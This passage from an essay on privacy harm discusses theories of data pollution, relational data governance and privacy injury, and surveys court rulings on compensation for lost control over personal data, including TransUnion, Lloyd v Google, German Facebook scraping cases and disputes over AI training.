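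Ben-Shahar's clearest example is Strava, an app for recording runs and bicycle rides. The company published a map of its users' combined routes, and clusters of exercise in remote places revealed where American forces were based, without the map needing to expose any individual runner. He also discusses Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He argues that the main injury was to the electoral system, and that people whose votes were influenced may have been quite satisfied with their choice. Strava is the stronger case because it remains unclear whether Cambridge Analytica's advertisements changed many votes.

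Ben-Shahar uses the comparison to explain the privacy paradox. In his view, people worry about how data affects society but not much about how it affects them personally, so they can tell pollsters they are alarmed and keep sharing their data without contradicting themselves. This may be part of the explanation, but people also have personal concerns, such as the dislike of human reviewers that Zou found.

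Paying users for their data would not reduce this kind of harm, just as giving drivers money would not clean the air. Ben-Shahar considers limits on what companies may collect, a tax on collecting personal data, and liability for the full social cost of leaks. *Data pollution and the problem with individual privacy*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly argues that a user and a platform can consent to a deal that harms strangers, as a factory and its customer can agree to one that poisons the neighbours' air.

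One objection is that harm to the public seems to be made up of harms, or risks of harm, to individuals. Pollution matters because people breathe it, and if a public good deteriorates without ever leaving anyone worse off, it is hard to see what the harm is. The Strava map was dangerous because an attacker could have used it to kill particular soldiers. The fifth premise still fails, because a soldier's increased risk of death is not trivial. But the objection does suggest that the difference between private and public harm is often who can trace the damage.

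Ben-Shahar's argument also gives some support to the defenders. He sees little evidence that data collection measurably impairs people's emotional health, dignity or autonomy, and he insists that data can have public benefits. His main example, in drafts of his forthcoming book *Why Fear Data*, is car insurance priced by tracking how people drive. From studies of drivers who signed up, he estimates that tracking cuts fatal accidents by about 30 per cent and would save 12,000 American lives a year if every car had it. California nevertheless forbids insurers to track anything but mileage, even with the driver's consent.

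The estimate may be too high, since people who choose to be monitored may respond more than people forced to accept monitoring. But even a tenth of the effect would save 1,200 lives. Kamm's point about sore throats applies directly here, because drivers' unease about tracking is weighed against other people's lives, but it does not apply to a chatbot company that wants to improve its product.

### Adam's tattoo and Ben's arrest

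In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen gives an example in which the person who shares the data is content but someone else is harmed. Adam used to belong to a gang and regrets it. He uploads pictures of his tattoos to a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the website and uses the pictures to train software to recognise gang tattoos. The police use the software to choose people to watch more closely, and they detain Ben, who has the same tattoo as Adam.

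The example is hypothetical, though in 2018 activists reported that the FBI had given 19 companies and academic groups images of prisoners' tattoos to develop this kind of software. Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company "vertical" and the relation between Adam and Ben "horizontal". Privacy law mostly governs the vertical one. Giving Adam a stronger right to refuse would not help Ben, because Adam doesn't want to refuse. In a shorter essay for the LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen concludes that a population's interests in data "cannot be reduced to individual data subject rights" and calls for democratic decisions about how organisations may use data. The citizens' councils Kasy proposes would be one way to make those decisions.

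One could object that Ben's injury is an ordinary individual harm. He could complain about the police stopping him without any theory of data relations, and about the software if it treats everyone with a certain tattoo as a gang member. But anyone who argues this already concedes that one person's data can help cause another person's serious injury. Strictly, Ben's case also falls outside the no-cost claim, which concerns only the people whose data companies take. A defender of that claim could therefore win the argument about Adam without addressing Ben's injury.

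### Wrongs without harm

Other critics accept that most people lose little or nothing but say that companies wrong them anyway. A company that trains on a woman's posts without asking may wrong her in the same way that a landlord wrongs a tenant by letting himself in without permission. Critics who hold this view don't have to put a price on privacy, trace an injury or add up losses. Their view also fits the polls on permission.

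It does require people to have a right that the company violates. A tenant's right to keep her landlord out is well established, but there is no similar agreement about who may learn from a public post. Treating personal data as property could fill this gap, but the law professor Bambauer rejects that as "unworkable and unprincipled". The man who asked a chatbot for low-sugar dinners illustrates one difficulty. If his mother owned the fact that she has diabetes, he would need her permission to mention it to a friend, a pharmacist or his wife.

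Critics can reply that not every right is a property right. A doctor who gossips about a patient wrongs her because he breaks a confidence, not because he steals anything. Contextual integrity supports a similar claim against a company that uses a private conversation in a way the user had no reason to expect. The claim is weaker for a public blog post, and weaker still if the company clearly explained its policy and let people opt out.

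The maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles can apply to wrongs as well as harms. Stepping briefly onto a neighbour's lawn is a trespass, but few people think it deserves punishment. So even if training AI on people's data without permission is a wrong, critics still have to show that it is a serious one. Scale is relevant because a company that ignores permission in a billion cases, as a matter of policy, can't describe its conduct as a momentary slip.

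### Risk, anxiety and lost control

The law professors Citron and Solove want American courts to recognise more kinds of privacy harm. Their list includes physical, financial and reputational injury, which courts already accept, as well as distress, manipulation, broken expectations, loss of control and the chilling effect that makes people censor themselves.

They argue that courts should take risk seriously because the damage often depends on what somebody does with the data later. If one company improperly passes a woman's records to another, the second might misuse them next week, in ten years or never. By the time it does, the deadline for suing may have passed. Anxiety can also be a real loss even if the feared event never happens, since the months a person spends checking her bank account are lost either way.

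Loss of control is the hardest of these to assess. Citron and Solove define harm as leaving people or society worse off, and cite the philosopher Joel Feinberg's test of whether a person's interest is in a worse condition than it would otherwise have been. Losing control over personal information makes a person worse off immediately if that control is valuable in itself. If control is valuable only because it prevents misuse, someone who loses it and suffers no misuse is as well off as before. Lin's smartwatch experiment suggests many people value control for its own sake, but usually not very much.

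Sceptics worry that anyone can claim a data breach made them anxious, and that a judge has no reliable way to check. They also worry that newspaper coverage could create the injury, if people who had been calm learned from it that they were supposed to be afraid.

Another objection is that lawsuits over tiny losses mostly benefit lawyers. Few people would sue alone over a few dollars, so lawyers combine their claims in a class action. Citron and Solove concede that many of these cases amount to a "shake down" in which companies pay the lawyers to go away. The damages can also be far out of proportion to the losses. US credit reporting law entitles each victim of a wilful violation to at least $100, which would come to at least $10 billion for 100 million people. In *Risk and Anxiety*, an earlier article about data breaches, Solove and Citron explain that judges hesitate to recognise harm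 partly because they fear bankrupting a company to give each victim almost nothing.

The third worry is that people will invent injuries. Melody Stoops, an American woman, bought 35 mobile phones hoping to receive illegal marketing calls, for which the law allows $500 each. A federal court dismissed her case in 2016, reasoning that calls she had wanted could not have disturbed her. Citron and Solove defend Stoops, arguing that she caught companies breaking the law when the authorities rarely did. In one year people made 47,704 complaints under that law, and the responsible agency issued 23 citations.

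That defence is persuasive about the companies' conduct, but it does not show that she was harmed. Citron and Solove's better answer is to separate the purposes of a lawsuit. Claimants should have to prove harm if the purpose is compensation, but if it is to deter companies from breaking the law, courts should set a penalty large enough to do so without asking about harm. This would remove the pressure to describe every violation as an injury and let courts punish a company without multiplying a small sum by a billion.

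### What courts have required

Courts in different countries have reached different conclusions about lost control over data.

| Court and year | What happened | Sum involved | Is lost control alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2021 | A credit agency wrongly linked 8,185 people to a list of terrorists and criminals | More than $60 million awarded by a jury | No, not for damages in federal court |
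| Britain, 2021 | Google secretly tracked about 4 million iPhone users | About £3 billion claimed, or £750 each | No, under the law then in force |
| European Union, 2023 | Austria's postal service guessed a man's political leanings | €1,000 claimed | Left open, but later rulings say it can be |
| Germany, 2024 | Outsiders scraped Facebook users' data and published it | About €100 suggested for the claimant | Yes |

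*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, a 2021 US Supreme Court case, involved a credit agency that compared people's names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion checked only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. When one of them, Sergio Ramirez, tried to buy a car in California, the salesman refused to sell to him because Ramirez was on a "terrorist list". His wife had to buy the car in her own name. Ramirez also cancelled a trip to Mexico.

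A jury awarded each of the 8,185 people $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. An appeal court reduced the total to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then ruled 5–4 that only 1,853 of them could sue over the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports, and no one else's, to other businesses during the seven months covered by the case. The other 6,332 had the same false alert on file, but nobody outside the company had seen it. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2021), the majority compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer.

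This reasoning resembles the access account. The majority accepted that a serious and imminent risk can justify an order to stop a practice, but not damages for a risk that never materialised. But the risk in this case was not trivial, since TransUnion sent out the reports of 1,853 of the 8,185 people, or about 23 per cent, in seven months. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, called the company's conduct "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress", according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*.

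In *Lloyd v Google LLC* (2021), Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of about 4 million people whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked in 2011 and 2012 to help advertisers target them. He sought the same sum for each person to avoid investigating individual cases. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It interpreted "damage" in the Data Protection Act 1998 as financial loss or distress caused by unlawful processing, and not the processing itself. It also said that each claimant would have to show what Google had done with their data.

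To treat everyone alike, Lloyd had to rely on what they all had in common. According to the National Law Review, this meant basing the claim on someone whom Google had tracked on a single visit to one website and who had seen no targeted advertisements as a result. That person's claim did not merit compensation. The ruling left some other routes open because Lloyd had not sued for misuse of private information, as the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2021) noted. Another claimant did sue for misuse, over 1.6 million patients' records that a London hospital trust had shared with Google's DeepMind, but lost in the Court of Appeal in December 2024 because the patients' circumstances differed too much. In 2025 the same court made individual claims easier in a case about pension statements posted to police officers' old addresses. It held that British data protection law sets no minimum level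 of seriousness and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm.

### The European rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union began to define damage under the GDPR in May 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, Österreichische Post. The company had used statistics to predict people's political sympathies and had linked one man to a party he disliked. It did not share the prediction, but he was offended and asked for €1,000. The court ruled that a claimant must show damage, not just a breach of the GDPR, to receive compensation. But the damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness, so courts have little room to reject a claim because the loss is small.

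In later cases, the court considered how little harm can count as damage. In December 2023, after hackers had taken millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency, it held that fear of misuse can be damage if the fear is well founded. The following month, it considered the case of a German customer whose paperwork an electronics shop had handed to the wrong person. Staff got the paperwork back within half an hour, and the other customer had not read it. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough. The facts closely resemble Macnish's story of the diary in the café, and Macnish could accept the result. In October 2024, the court added that even a brief loss of control can be damage, provided the claimant proves they suffered it.

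In *VI ZR 10/24* (2024), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, applied these rulings to Facebook. Outsiders had exploited a function for finding people by telephone number, and data from more than 500 million users appeared online in April 2021, according to the law firm DLA Piper. One German user sued. A court in Bonn awarded €250, but an appeal court in Cologne awarded nothing (Loschelder, 2024). The Bundesgerichtshof held that even a temporary loss of control over personal data can count as damage, without any misuse or other noticeable consequences. It sent the case back to Cologne and suggested damages of about €100.

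Baker Tilly's *Non-material damages* (2024) stresses how low that sum is. But the leak affected about six million people in Germany, so Facebook would owe roughly €600 million there if everyone claimed it. The claimant also succeeded on compensation for future damage, an order restricting the use of certain data, and legal fees (Taylor Wessing, 2024). The finding that the company must pay for future damage is a sensible answer to Citron and Solove's problem of timing, because the user does not have to prove today what a criminal might do in five years.

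A lower German court put the question of lost control to the Court of Justice again in 2025, but an appeal court in Nuremberg thought the earlier rulings had already settled it, according to a decision published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's online collection of laws and judgments. In September 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves it. That case concerned a bank that had sent a job applicant's salary details to the wrong person.

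### Personal data in AI training

The 2025 decisions closest to AI training mostly concerned whether companies may use personal data rather than what people lose when they do. In May 2025, the appeal court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. After a preliminary review, the court found that Meta could rely on a legitimate interest, partly because users could object or make their posts private. Since it considered the training lawful, it had no reason to assess whether anyone had suffered damage.

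A California law against eavesdropping lets people claim $5,000 per violation without proving any financial loss. People who had telephoned companies such as Verizon used it to sue Google, whose software helped handle the calls. In February 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, allowed the case to proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to train its AI models, whether or not it had done so.

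Clearview AI settled a class action over the faces it had scraped for its recognition tool. The company could not afford a large payment, so the settlement gave class members a 23 per cent stake in it, worth an estimated $51.75 million. A judge approved the settlement in March 2025. Some critics objected that the victims would now profit only if Clearview did. The case shows that the worry about bankrupting companies is real, but because the settlement was a compromise, it did not establish how much anyone lost.

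Claimants in such cases often can't find out whether a company used their data. Solow-Niederman (2026), in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, points out that OpenAI has argued that its training data is public, and so free of privacy and copyright restrictions, while refusing to disclose it on the grounds that it is confidential. A claimant who had to meet the British test by showing what a company did with her own data would need the records that the company keeps secret.

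### When a court refuses to compensate

Neither the *TransUnion* court nor the *Lloyd* court was asked the general question of whether people who lose control of their data lose anything, though defenders of the fifth premise might take the rulings as evidence that they don't. The American judges decided who may sue in federal court, and state courts generally do not apply the same rule. The British judges interpreted one section of a statute that Parliament had already replaced. They also said that Lloyd could have asked the court to decide first whether Google had broken the law, and that individuals could then have claimed compensation separately.

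Lloyd did not do so, probably because it would have cost too much. If, hypothetically, it cost £2,000 to prove a loss of £750, a sensible person would not sue, and the courts would record no injury. The problem is worst for small losses, which the fifth premise is about. Successful claims for small sums will therefore probably be rare whether or not people suffer small losses.

A comparison with Germany supports the same point. A Facebook user whose telephone number leaks loses the same thing in Britain as in Germany. Yet a judge in Bonn valued that loss at €250, an appeal court in Cologne at nothing, and the Bundesgerichtshof at about €100. The differences between countries and between courts come from the law and the judges' opinions.

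For the same reason, critics cannot treat an award as a measurement of harm. The €100 is a judge's estimate of what is appropriate, and most of the jury's award in *TransUnion* was meant to punish the company. A California claimant could receive $5,000 for a call that caused her no distress.
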